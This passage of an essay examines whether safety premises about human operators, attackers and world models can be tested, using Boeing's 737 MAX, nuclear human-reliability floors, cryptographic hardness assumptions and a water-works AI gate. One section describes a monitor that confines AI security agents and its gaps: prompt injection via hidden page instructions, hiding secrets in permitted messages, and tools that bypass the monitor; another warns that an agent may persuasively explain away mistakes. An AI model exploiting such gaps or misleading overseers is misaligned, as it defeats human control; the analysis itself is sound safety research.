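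Another reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a person's true wants and biases could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also concede this, so they limit their simplicity result to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. That restriction seems fair, since otherwise the choice of language would serve as a normative assumption.

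Later work examines how much can be recovered rather than whether everything can. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which reward functions remain possible under each of the common models of human choice. They also give exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inference fails. These conditions matter because the standard models are wrong in most applications, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A safety argument can then assume only that raters stay within certain limits of the model. This weaker premise is easier to believe, but checking it still seems to require some independent knowledge of what the raters want.

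Economists have a similar problem when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits observed behaviour perfectly. This reward can still differ from the true one, and the two can imply different behaviour once the environment changes. Experiments that change the environment can help, and some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits.

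This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the economists' methods assume that people choose optimally given their beliefs, perhaps with some noise, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any kind of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on human ratings can produce useful behaviour even though the ratings only partly determine the reward.

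The same economics paper describes an easier case, in which the reward is already known. A server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing reveals something about her beliefs, because nobody has to guess what she wants. Planted proposals at the water works have the same advantage. The testers decide in advance that a dose is harmful, so approving it is a mistake whatever the operator's motives. H also avoids much of the ambiguity, because it is only about what the operator does, not what she wants.

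### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Premises about behaviour can still fail after a test. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing had assumed about pilots. According to the report, the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

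Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It made four assumptions about the crew:

- They readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
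- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by making the stabiliser in an engineering simulator move as MCAS would move it. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. But Boeing was studying the response to the movement regardless of its cause, so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, a faulty sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

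Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major event should be improbable and might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to act at lower speeds, pilots assessed it again in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. The rating also determined how strict the safety requirements for the supporting systems had to be, so an optimistic premise about pilots could weaken the engineering meant to protect them.

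Three crews then met the fault in service, each with a sensor on the left side reading too high:

- On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. They flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed.
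- On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 movements over six minutes with the electric trim. They didn't fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight, the crew countered the first movement only partly. They cut off the electric trim after the second, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the trim was back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the nose went down.

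None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, though one landed safely. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots.

Boeing's simulator test could have refuted the premise that crews respond promptly in service, since pilots might have struggled even with the movement alone. But it could hardly have confirmed the premise, because a good result was about as likely if crews respond promptly only when nothing else is going wrong (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Testing a thousand more pilots in the same way would have shown more precisely how pilots handle the movement alone, but not how they handle it when other things are going wrong.

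Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew flew four months later. The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for validating assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

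The FAA's directive of November 2020, which set the conditions for the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again, required new software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors, lets MCAS act only once for each high reading, and limits how far it moves the stabilizer to what pilots can counter with the control column alone. These changes make safety depend less on the pilots' response, whether or not that response has become more reliable.

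### Limits on human reliability in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers estimate risk by listing accident sequences, which are chains of equipment failures and human errors that end in damage. Operating experience provides failure rates for most equipment, but collecting such data for the most important human errors isn't feasible, according to *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. Analysts use models instead, all of which include some expert judgement. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that there are about fifty such models worldwide and that many of the conventional ones lack a strong basis in data.

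These models can produce implausible numbers. If an accident requires three human errors, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying the probabilities gives 1 in a billion. NRC guidance suggests that the joint probability of all the human errors in one sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The stated reason is that other causes of joint failure, even a heart attack, are hard to rule out.

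*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) sets out the case for a lower limit on the estimated probability that several human errors occur together. Software drops sequences with tiny probabilities from the final results, so a reviewer may never see an important one. Analysts also vary widely in how well they handle dependence between errors. No model includes everything that can affect a whole crew, such as a poor safety culture or a colleague's injury. A false picture of the plant's condition can also persist and lead to one bad decision after another.

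Analysts usually handle dependence by estimating how likely the second error is once the first has happened. EPRI describes a common scale that puts this probability at about 0.05 for low dependence, 0.15 for moderate, 0.5 for high and 1 for complete. Even low dependence has a large effect. The two operators who each miss 1 harmful proposal in 150 meet H's requirement only if their misses are independent. With low dependence they would both miss 1 harmful proposal in 3,000, and with high dependence 1 in 300.

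Presley and colleagues also explain how a floor can distort the results. Consider two sequences that start with the same event, where one needs human errors 1, 2 and 3 and the other needs errors 1, 2 and 4. An analyst calculates a very low probability for each combination and raises it to the floor of 0.00001, so together they contribute 0.00002. If the floor mainly represents the chance that a crew member has a heart attack, one heart attack would cause both combinations, and the correct total is 0.00001. The analyst has counted the same heart attack twice, and would count it a hundred times if there were a hundred such sequences.

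A floor also gives the same probability to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five. This can mislead managers who use the rankings to plan training. Because the floor represents unknown causes, it also doesn't show what to improve. EPRI acknowledges that all the proposed minimum values rest on judgement rather than objective evidence. Its survey of six utilities found joint floors ranging from 0.00001 down to 0.0000005, and some utilities used none.

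EPRI suggested varying the floor with the conditions. For a single simple task, it proposed 0.0001 if time is short or distraction is possible, and 0.00001 for a familiar, well-practised response with plenty of time and no distractions. A French-named method, MERMOS, takes a different approach and adds a term for the unknown:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum P(\text{identified failure scenarios}) + P_r,$$

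where the residual probability $P_r$ is between 0.00001 and 0.0001. This has the advantage of keeping the allowance for unknown causes visible, whatever the rest of the analysis shows.

*Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells British inspectors to scrutinise single or combined human error probabilities below 0.00001. It also says that plant owners must not use a limiting value instead of studying the task.

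H's miss rate of 0.00005 looks ambitious by these standards. Under the NRC guidance that EPRI quotes, 0.001 to 0.0001 is reasonable for a simple, familiar action with clear signals, good procedures and plenty of time. At 0.0001, 20 harmful proposals a year would give a 0.2 per cent chance of a harmful dose, which is twice the owner's target. At 0.001, the chance would be 2 per cent. Judging an unfamiliar chemical proposal is also harder than the actions the guidance covers, and an AI agent may write very persuasive explanations for its mistakes. Nuclear floors allow for heart attacks and distraction, but they weren't designed for an opponent trying to persuade the crew.

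### Approving actions and catching bad ones

People easily confuse the approval rate of a person who supervises an AI agent with that person's catch rate. The approval rate is the share of all proposals that the person approves, while the catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the person rejects. Ordinary logs record the approval rate, but H depends on the catch rate.

A high approval rate could mean that the agent is good, that the operator is careless, or both. At the water works, 20 of the agent's 2,000 proposals each year are harmful. An operator who judged every proposal correctly would approve 99 per cent of them, and one who signed everything unread would approve 100 per cent. An operator who approved all 20 harmful proposals and rejected 20 harmless ones would also approve 99 per cent.

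To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which actions were bad. Testers can plant bad actions, or experts can review a random sample of what the operator approved. Small tests leave wide margins of error. If operators catch 57 of 60 planted actions, their observed miss rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 12 per cent.

The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves. ONR asks inspectors to look for cases where people rely so much on automatic protection that they no longer do their own part reliably. An operator who has seen 500 sound proposals in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. A new version of the agent may also make different mistakes or explain them more convincingly, so a catch rate measured with the old version may not apply to the new one.

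### Stating H at a strength the evidence can bear

The owner can turn H into a premise that tests support by taking these steps:

1. Say what the operator does, and leave out what the operator wants or understands.
2. Name the people, shifts, agent version, screen layout and kinds of proposal that the tests cover.
3. List what would accompany a real harmful proposal, such as alarms, phone calls and a persuasive explanation, and include these in the tests.
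4. Claim the upper bound on the miss rate, not the rate observed.
5. Add an allowance for causes that the tests leave out. If a second person checks the proposals, assume some dependence unless there is evidence against it.
6. Put the result into the safety argument and write down how far it falls short.

Suppose the owner hides 60 harmful proposals a year among the ordinary ones. This raises the share of harmful proposals from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, which may make operators slightly more alert. The gate must also stop any planted dose that an operator approves, so the engineers have to extend their proof to cover this.

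After a year without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 5 per cent. With 20 real harmful proposals a year, the chance of a harmful dose could then be as high as 63 per cent. Supporting a miss rate of 1 in 100 takes 300 trials without a miss, which would take five years, and few owners will keep the same agent that long. At such miss rates, an allowance of 0.0001 for unknown causes makes almost no difference. It matters only if somebody claims a miss rate close to what H requires.

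After five clean years with the same agent, the owner could write: "With the present shifts, agent and screen, operators approve at most 1 in 100 harmful proposals of the kinds tested." The safety argument requires a rate 200 times lower, for every kind of harmful proposal. The owner has to record that difference as a residual assumption or add a barrier that doesn't rely on the operator.

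## Premises about what an attacker can do

Premise A at the water works is that nobody but the operator can produce a valid approval. Unlike an operator who makes a mistake, an attacker deliberately looks for a case the engineers overlooked, so past attempts can't be used to estimate how likely the next one is to succeed. Security researchers disagree about what evidence can show in this situation. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, and that this makes many common claims about defences impossible to refute.

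### Why defences accumulate

Herley's argument concerns the set $Y$ of all systems that will never suffer a harmful outcome.

1. A break-in proves that a system is outside $Y$. A quiet year doesn't prove that it is inside, because the break-in may still be to come. Nobody can therefore observe that a system belongs to $Y$.
2. To call a defence necessary is to claim that every system in $Y$ has it.
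3. Refuting this claim would take a system that is in $Y$ and lacks the defence. By step 1, nobody can observe such a system.
4. A proof doesn't help, because it needs a premise that already limits what $Y$ can contain. No observation could refute that premise either.
5. New attacks can therefore justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify dropping one.

Suppose a consultant tells the owner that the gate is insecure unless the operator changes the signing key every month. A thief misusing an old key would seem to confirm the claim, but fifteen years with one key and no incident wouldn't refute it, because the consultant can reply that nothing has happened yet. Herley used a six-character lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and that doesn't refute the usual password advice either.

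Changing the definition of security doesn't solve the problem. The owner could define it as passing a list of checks, and anyone can observe whether a system passes. But an attacker may get in by a route the list omits, and nobody can show that a particular check was needed. The owner could instead call a system secure only if harm could not happen, but nobody can observe that.

The consultant might claim only that monthly changes improve security. If waterworks that change their keys every month suffer as many break-ins as those that don't, the consultant can still say that the changes matter only when another defence fails. Herley compares this to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. The attack may also be too rare for a study to detect a benefit. If it affects one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several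 years.

The resulting list of defences can become impossible to follow. People are told to use a different password for every account, which is sufficient to stop a breach at one account from affecting another. For 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, this means memorising 4,525 random bits, as much information as the first 1,362 digits of π. Herley attributes this to people treating many sufficient measures as if each were necessary.

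Observation can refute some premises about what an attacker can do, but not others. One forged signature would refute "The attacker cannot forge a signature", which states a limit. No observation would refute a premise that states an ability, such as "The attacker can read the file of stored passwords", because an attacker who hasn't done so may do so tomorrow. Proofs that a defence is sufficient rely on limits, whereas arguments that a defence is necessary rely on abilities.

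However, Herley assumes that people recognise a harmful outcome when it occurs. A forged approval at the water works would pass the same check as a genuine one and look the same in the gate's log. A refutation of A could therefore go unnoticed unless someone compares the log with the operator's own record.

### Replies to Herley

A claim about attackers can be checked if it names a period. Anyone with good records can settle "Nobody will forge an approval in 2027" at the end of that year. Herley's argument allows for this, since it applies only to claims with no time limit. But the owner has to decide in January whether to rely on the claim, and a lack of forgeries in 2026 is a good guide to 2027 only if the attackers and their tools stay much the same.

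As a partial remedy, Herley suggests stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. The consultant could predict that, among waterworks where a thief has copied a key, those that change keys monthly will suffer fewer forged approvals. If enough such cases show no difference, the prediction is false and the owner can drop the monthly changes. Few common recommendations come with such a prediction, and Herley found none for the standard advice on passwords.

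A more ambitious reply is that security claims can improve through their failures. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, takes this idea from Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which counterexamples force people to sharpen their definitions and theorems. Böhme applies it to formal proofs by adding an attack stage:

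1. Prove that the system is secure under stated assumptions.
2. Attack the real system, looking especially for false assumptions and for properties that nobody thought to require.
3. When an attack succeeds, find out why the proof didn't exclude it, and correct the assumptions, the required properties or the logic until the formal model shows the flaw too.
4. Repair the system, prove it secure again, and return to step 2.

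This gives engineers a way to make a premise such as A more accurate over time, and it makes a successful attack useful beyond the flaw it exposes. But the procedure stops when nobody can find another attack, and by step 1 of Herley's argument, that doesn't show that none exists. Böhme accepts this and says that nobody can ever call a security technique effective in absolute terms. The procedure also has no step for removing a defence, so it doesn't stop defences from accumulating.

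Böhme also suggests measuring security by price. If nobody claims a company's reward for reporting a flaw, that suggests finding one costs more than the reward. Between 2016 and 2021, two brokers' prices for a complete set of unknown flaws in a phone's operating system rose to between $2.5 million and $3 million, and a third broker later offered $20 million. These prices give the owner a rough idea of what an attacker might have to spend. They are a less useful guide to someone who finds a flaw and would rather use it than sell it.

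### What an adversary model contains

A security proof can't cover an attacker who can do anything, so it has to state what the attacker knows, can reach, can compute and can spend. For example, *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers AI agents that companies use to look for weaknesses in their own websites. Such an agent needs to attack only the company's site, even if a page on the site contains hidden instructions meant to misdirect the agent.

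The client's permission becomes a formal contract. In one example, the agent may only read pages on the client's domain, make at most 10,000 requests, and send its findings only to the client's dashboard. A program called the monitor intercepts every action the agent proposes. It allows the action only if the target is in scope, the contract permits that kind of action and doesn't forbid it, the budget isn't exhausted, and any declared findings go to an approved recipient.

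David and colleagues prove that the actions that get through always satisfy the contract, for any finite sequence $P$ of proposals:

$$\text{Run}_C(P) \models C.$$

$\text{Run}_C(P)$ is the list of actions that the monitor allows, and $\models C$ means that the list satisfies contract $C$. The proof is by induction, like the gate's. A refused proposal leaves the list unchanged, and an allowed one has just passed every check. Neither proof depends on the agent's intentions.

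Their adversary model can be set beside the one that A implies:

| | Guarantee for security agents | Premise A at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent act outside its scope or leak its findings | Get the gate to accept an approval that the operator never gave |
| Knowledge | Everything that passes between agent and target, or only part of it | The gate's code and past approvals, but not the signing key |
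| Access | Controls the target site; cannot alter or bypass the monitor | Can send messages to the gate; cannot use the key |
| Computing power | No limit stated | Too little to forge a signature |
| Budget | No limit stated; the 10,000 requests limit the agent | Not yet stated |

The guarantee for security agents holds however much computing power the attacker has, because it assumes limits only on the attacker's access. The most important premise is that the monitor sees every relevant action before it takes effect. The proof checker Lean has verified the central theorems, but it can't verify this premise, which depends on how engineers install the monitor. If the agent acquires a tool that bypasses the monitor, the guarantee no longer applies.

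The monitor's guarantees also depend on what the attacker can see. If the attacker sees everything the agent does on the site, the monitor can still keep the agent within its scope, but it can guarantee less about secrecy because the agent's behaviour reveals information. The model leaves out the content of permitted messages and the timing of actions, so the monitor may be unable to distinguish a run that hides a secret in an allowed message from one that doesn't. David and colleagues list these gaps, which helps a client decide whether they matter.

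### Proofs that survived their premises

Sometimes an attack succeeds against a system that has been proved secure without revealing any error in the proof. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake that sets up a protected Wi-Fi connection keeps the encryption key secret and confirms both parties' identities. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens disclosed a serious flaw in the same handshake. Both proved properties still held, but the proof's model had omitted when a device installs the key, so the proof didn't establish that the device installs it only once.

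The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, is a second case. Böhme describes a 2013 proof that it keeps one program's information from another. The proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in how processors work that can reveal secrets through small differences in running time. The model used in the proof included what programs could read but not how long the processor took. Böhme says recovering the guarantee would require formally defining every way a secret can affect timing, including ways that future processors will introduce.

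A third case concerns programs that classify images. An attacker can sometimes change a picture so slightly that people don't notice and still make the program misclassify it. A certificate of robustness is a proof that the classifier $f$ gives the same answer for every change $\delta$ up to a fixed size $r$:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le r.$$

The size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. If each runs from 0 to 1, brightening the whole picture by 0.01 is a change of size $0.01\times\sqrt{150528}\approx 3.9$. Hardly anyone would notice this change, but a certificate with $r=0.5$, a typical value in research on pictures of this size, doesn't cover it. Attackers have no reason to keep their changes smaller than $r$, a limit that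 reflects what the mathematics can handle.

Proofs are useful despite these cases. Böhme calls seL4 one of the most secure systems ever built and says that proving it removed many bugs. The proofs also excluded whole classes of attack. But a list of explicit assumptions wouldn't have warned anyone about Wi-Fi key installation or processor timing, because nobody had thought to include them. Explicit assumptions can be just as fragile as unstated ones. Böhme describes a team that examined two processor designs with security proofs, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, and broke the protection by exploiting each one.

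### Problems that nobody can solve, so far

A's entry for computing power rests on cryptography. The security of a signature scheme usually depends on a mathematical problem that seems too hard to solve in practice. Cryptographers prove that anyone who could efficiently forge a signature without the key could also solve the problem. The claim that nobody can solve it is called a hardness assumption, and nobody has proved it for the schemes in common use.

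Moni Naor proposed in 2003 that cryptographers should judge assumptions about what an attacker can do by whether a public challenge could refute them. The assumption that nobody can factor large numbers passes this test, because anyone can multiply two secret primes and publish the product as a challenge. Someone who finds the two primes refutes the assumption for numbers of that size, and checking the answer takes a single multiplication.

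Some assumptions, such as knowledge assumptions, fail Naor's test. Under a knowledge assumption, anyone who produces a certain kind of answer must know the secret number behind it. More exactly, for every program that produces such answers, some other program can extract the secret from it. To refute this, someone would have to find a program for which no such extractor exists, and a challenge can't establish that none exists.

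In *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2016), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai argue that it isn't enough for an assumption to be refutable. A designer could assume that a new signature scheme is unforgeable. A forged signature would refute this assumption, but a "proof" of security based on it would only repeat it. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore want assumptions that are independent of the scheme they support. There is also better evidence for such assumptions, because many people may already have tried to solve a general problem, while few will have studied one that a designer recently invented.

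### What years of failure are worth

Years of failed attacks are evidence for a hardness assumption. Anyone who solves the problem refutes the assumption for every system that relies on it, so everyone's failed attempts count as evidence for all of those systems. People who succeed can become famous, which gives them a reason to publish. But ten years without a known solution don't give a yearly failure rate, because the problem is either easy to solve or it isn't, and later attempts may repeat the ideas of earlier ones.

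The likelihood ratio shows what this evidence depends on. Suppose that, if the problem had a weakness, researchers would have found it by now with probability $f$, and would have published it with probability $d$. If there is no weakness, nobody can publish one. The absence of a published attack then favours "no weakness" by a ratio of

$$\frac{1}{1-fd}.$$

If $f$ is 0.95 and finders always publish, the ratio is 20. If finders publish only half the time, it falls to 1.9, although the search was just as thorough.

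The ratio also has an upper limit, as it did for the operator who is careful only when watched. If a fraction $w$ of the probability of a weakness belongs to weaknesses that human methods would never find, the ratio can't exceed $1/w$, however many mathematicians fail to find a weakness. According to Business Standard's *AI's mathematical advances challenge assumptions behind digital security*, many unspoken assumptions about how people might find weaknesses rest on human intuitions about mathematics, which AI systems don't share.

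### The findings of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

The next disclosure did concern systems in use. On 2 December, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government cybersecurity bodies, announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses affecting some current cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US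 standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

The companies and the government agree that there is no immediate threat to the public. However, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA, in its release, called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The companies haven't published their methods or said which schemes are affected.

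Those schemes had a weakness throughout the years when no attack on them had been published. The lack of a published attack is also weaker evidence of security while the details are secret. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the people who know them are sworn to secrecy. In the formula, $d$ has fallen. An owner who reads that a signature scheme has "no known attack" can't tell whether nobody has found one or whether the finders aren't allowed to say.

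An owner must be careful about what counts as a refutation, as a separate set of results shows. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards (ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures). One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind these standards faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

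Two made-up formulas show how this can happen. Suppose one attack takes $2^{n/4}$ steps for a key of size $n$ and another takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$. At $n=1{,}000$, the first takes $2^{250}$ steps and the second about $2^{990}$, so the second is far slower. At $n=10{,}000$, the first takes $2^{2500}$ steps and the second about $2^{2350}$, so the second is faster. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the real attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

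Knodel points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the schemes that rely on it. The security proof establishes that the scheme is secure *if* the problem is hard. If the problem turns out to be easier than expected, the proof gives less support, but the scheme may still be secure at the sizes people use. Even a machine-checked proof of an attack needs interpretation, because such proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, as the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). A complete attack like the one on HAWK is easier to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether it works.

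Anthropic also tested whether the lattice result could threaten real systems and found that it could not, according to the announcement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The company still has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type behind both standards, and more in unstructured ones. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of independent cryptographers expects others to improve the attack soon. The group advises people to keep moving to the new standards, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to design systems that can switch schemes quickly.

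The gate could follow this advice by requiring two signatures on each approval, from schemes based on different problems. A forger would then have to break both schemes. This wouldn't help against a thief who steals one card that holds both keys.

AI can also make this kind of evidence stronger. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, wants designers to choose key sizes with AI-assisted attacks in mind. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that AI will at best give "real confidence" in the problems cryptographers have chosen.

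The formula supports this hope under two conditions. First, capable models must search for weaknesses and fail to find any. $f$ then rises and $w$ shrinks, because the search now includes methods that people wouldn't have tried. Second, the searchers must be willing to publish what they find, including how hard they looked. A statement that no attack is known is now much more informative if it includes the date, the models that tried and the computing power they used.

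### What testers can establish about attackers

In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers. In a capability evaluation, researchers measure what an AI model can do on a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Testers who break in show that an attacker with the same skills, access and time can do so, but if they fail, they show only that their own attempts didn't work. Either way, the result is a lower bound on what attackers can do.

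Böhme gives two examples from software. Engineers had used automatically generated inputs to test an intrusion detection program for years before a person reading the code found a one-line error that could have shut the program down. In a 2024 contest, one researcher broke into all four major web browsers, including Google's, although Google employs a red team that many consider the best in the world.

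The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an AI model has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the gate on each attempt, independently of the others. Testers who run it 10 times have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who runs it 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. Better tools or a newer model could also raise the chance per attempt. Anthropic's July results were a lower bound on what AI could do to cryptography, and by December Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that people actually use.

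Some upper bounds are still reasonable, but they come from other arguments. A machine that tries a billion billion keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Physics and economics make it safe to assume that nobody will do this. But the calculation limits only an attacker who tries keys one by one, and ruling out cleverer methods again requires a hardness assumption.

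### Wording A so that an attack could refute it

The owner can't test an assumption about what an attacker can do the way they could test a pump's maximum flow, but they can at least word it so that a successful attack would clearly refute it.

1. State what attackers cannot do, and name the outcome. An assumption about what they *can* do may be prudent, but no observation would correct it.
2. Specify the attacker's knowledge, access, computing power and budget. Herley warns against phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which are so elastic that nobody can show that a test met the condition.
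3. Specify the period. A forgery method discovered in 2040 can't change a dose that the pumps delivered in 2027. Secrets need a longer period, because an adversary can store encrypted data now and read it later.
4. Write separate premises for forging a signature and for stealing a key.
5. Choose a signature scheme whose hardness assumption a public challenge could refute, and which many other people have reason to attack.
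6. Make sure that somebody would notice a refutation. The operator could keep an independent list of approvals for a colleague to compare with the gate's log every day.
7. Pay outsiders to try, and record who tried, with which tools, for how long and at what cost.
8. Write down in advance which results will count as a refutation. A published attack that works at the gate's key size should count, while one that works only on enormous keys may just be a reason to review the choice.

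For the water works, the result might be two premises:

- **Forgery:** until the end of 2028, nobody without the signing key can produce a signature that the gate accepts, even with £1 billion of computing power.
- **Theft:** until the end of 2028, nobody outside the control-room staff can use the operator's key, even with £1 million and six months to prepare.

One forged signature would refute the first, and one stolen key would refute the second. But the gate's proof relied on the original A, which covered everyone. To complete the proof, the owner must also assume that no staff member or richer attacker will misuse or steal the key, and that nobody will spend more than £1 billion on forging a signature. No exercise with hired testers can confirm this, so it remains an assumption.

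## The premise that nothing important is missing from the model

The gate's proof also depends on N, the premise that the plant model covers every state the plant enters. The model describes the plant by a fixed list of variables, such as flow, temperature, acidity and chlorine, and defines a harmful dose in terms of them. The proof covers every combination of their values, including ones that have never occurred, but not a solvent missing from the list.

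Every proof about the world needs such a list. Suppose the engineers tried to allow for influences they hadn't described. Because they know nothing about these influences, they would have to include one that poisons the town whatever the gate does, and then they couldn't prove that the town is safe. To prove anything, they must assume that everything off the list is absent or too weak to matter. Logicians call the strict version of this the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the description doesn't state as false.

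Tests that engineers generate from the list can't show that the list is complete. Each one sets the listed variables to certain values and checks the model's prediction. These tests may expose a wrong equation, but none of them varies an unlisted influence, such as solvent in the water. They would come out the same whether or not the list is complete, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Tests on the real plant are better, because the river water may contain something the list omits. Such a test can refute N if the missing influence is present that day and somebody measures its effect.

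### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write an adequate list for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. For example, engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only faults in the code. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk on Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

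Living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A simulation also needs data about its starting point, and a Google project took several years to map one millionth of a human brain. Even with a finished proof about a machine, a buyer would have to establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

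Proponents reply that physical models are more complete than this suggests. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everyday physical processes, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models, based on extensive experiments. Engineers can also design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, as they did with the gate, so they don't have to verify arbitrary systems.

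This is a good answer for the gate's code, which people designed, but not for the river. Knowing the basic laws of physics doesn't give engineers a usable model of the river either, because they can't calculate a reservoir's behaviour from particle physics. They use approximations suited to particular conditions and take many of the numbers from measurements, so they still have to judge which effects to leave out.

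A commenter on Dickson's post objects that proponents want narrower guarantees than the ones the post attacks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much easier to prove than "this machine makes nothing harmful", because the pathogens are on a list. But the guarantee doesn't cover harmful sequences missing from that list.

Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality, which is partly unknown. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. A list of threats can have gaps too, but it takes far less work to write than a formal model.

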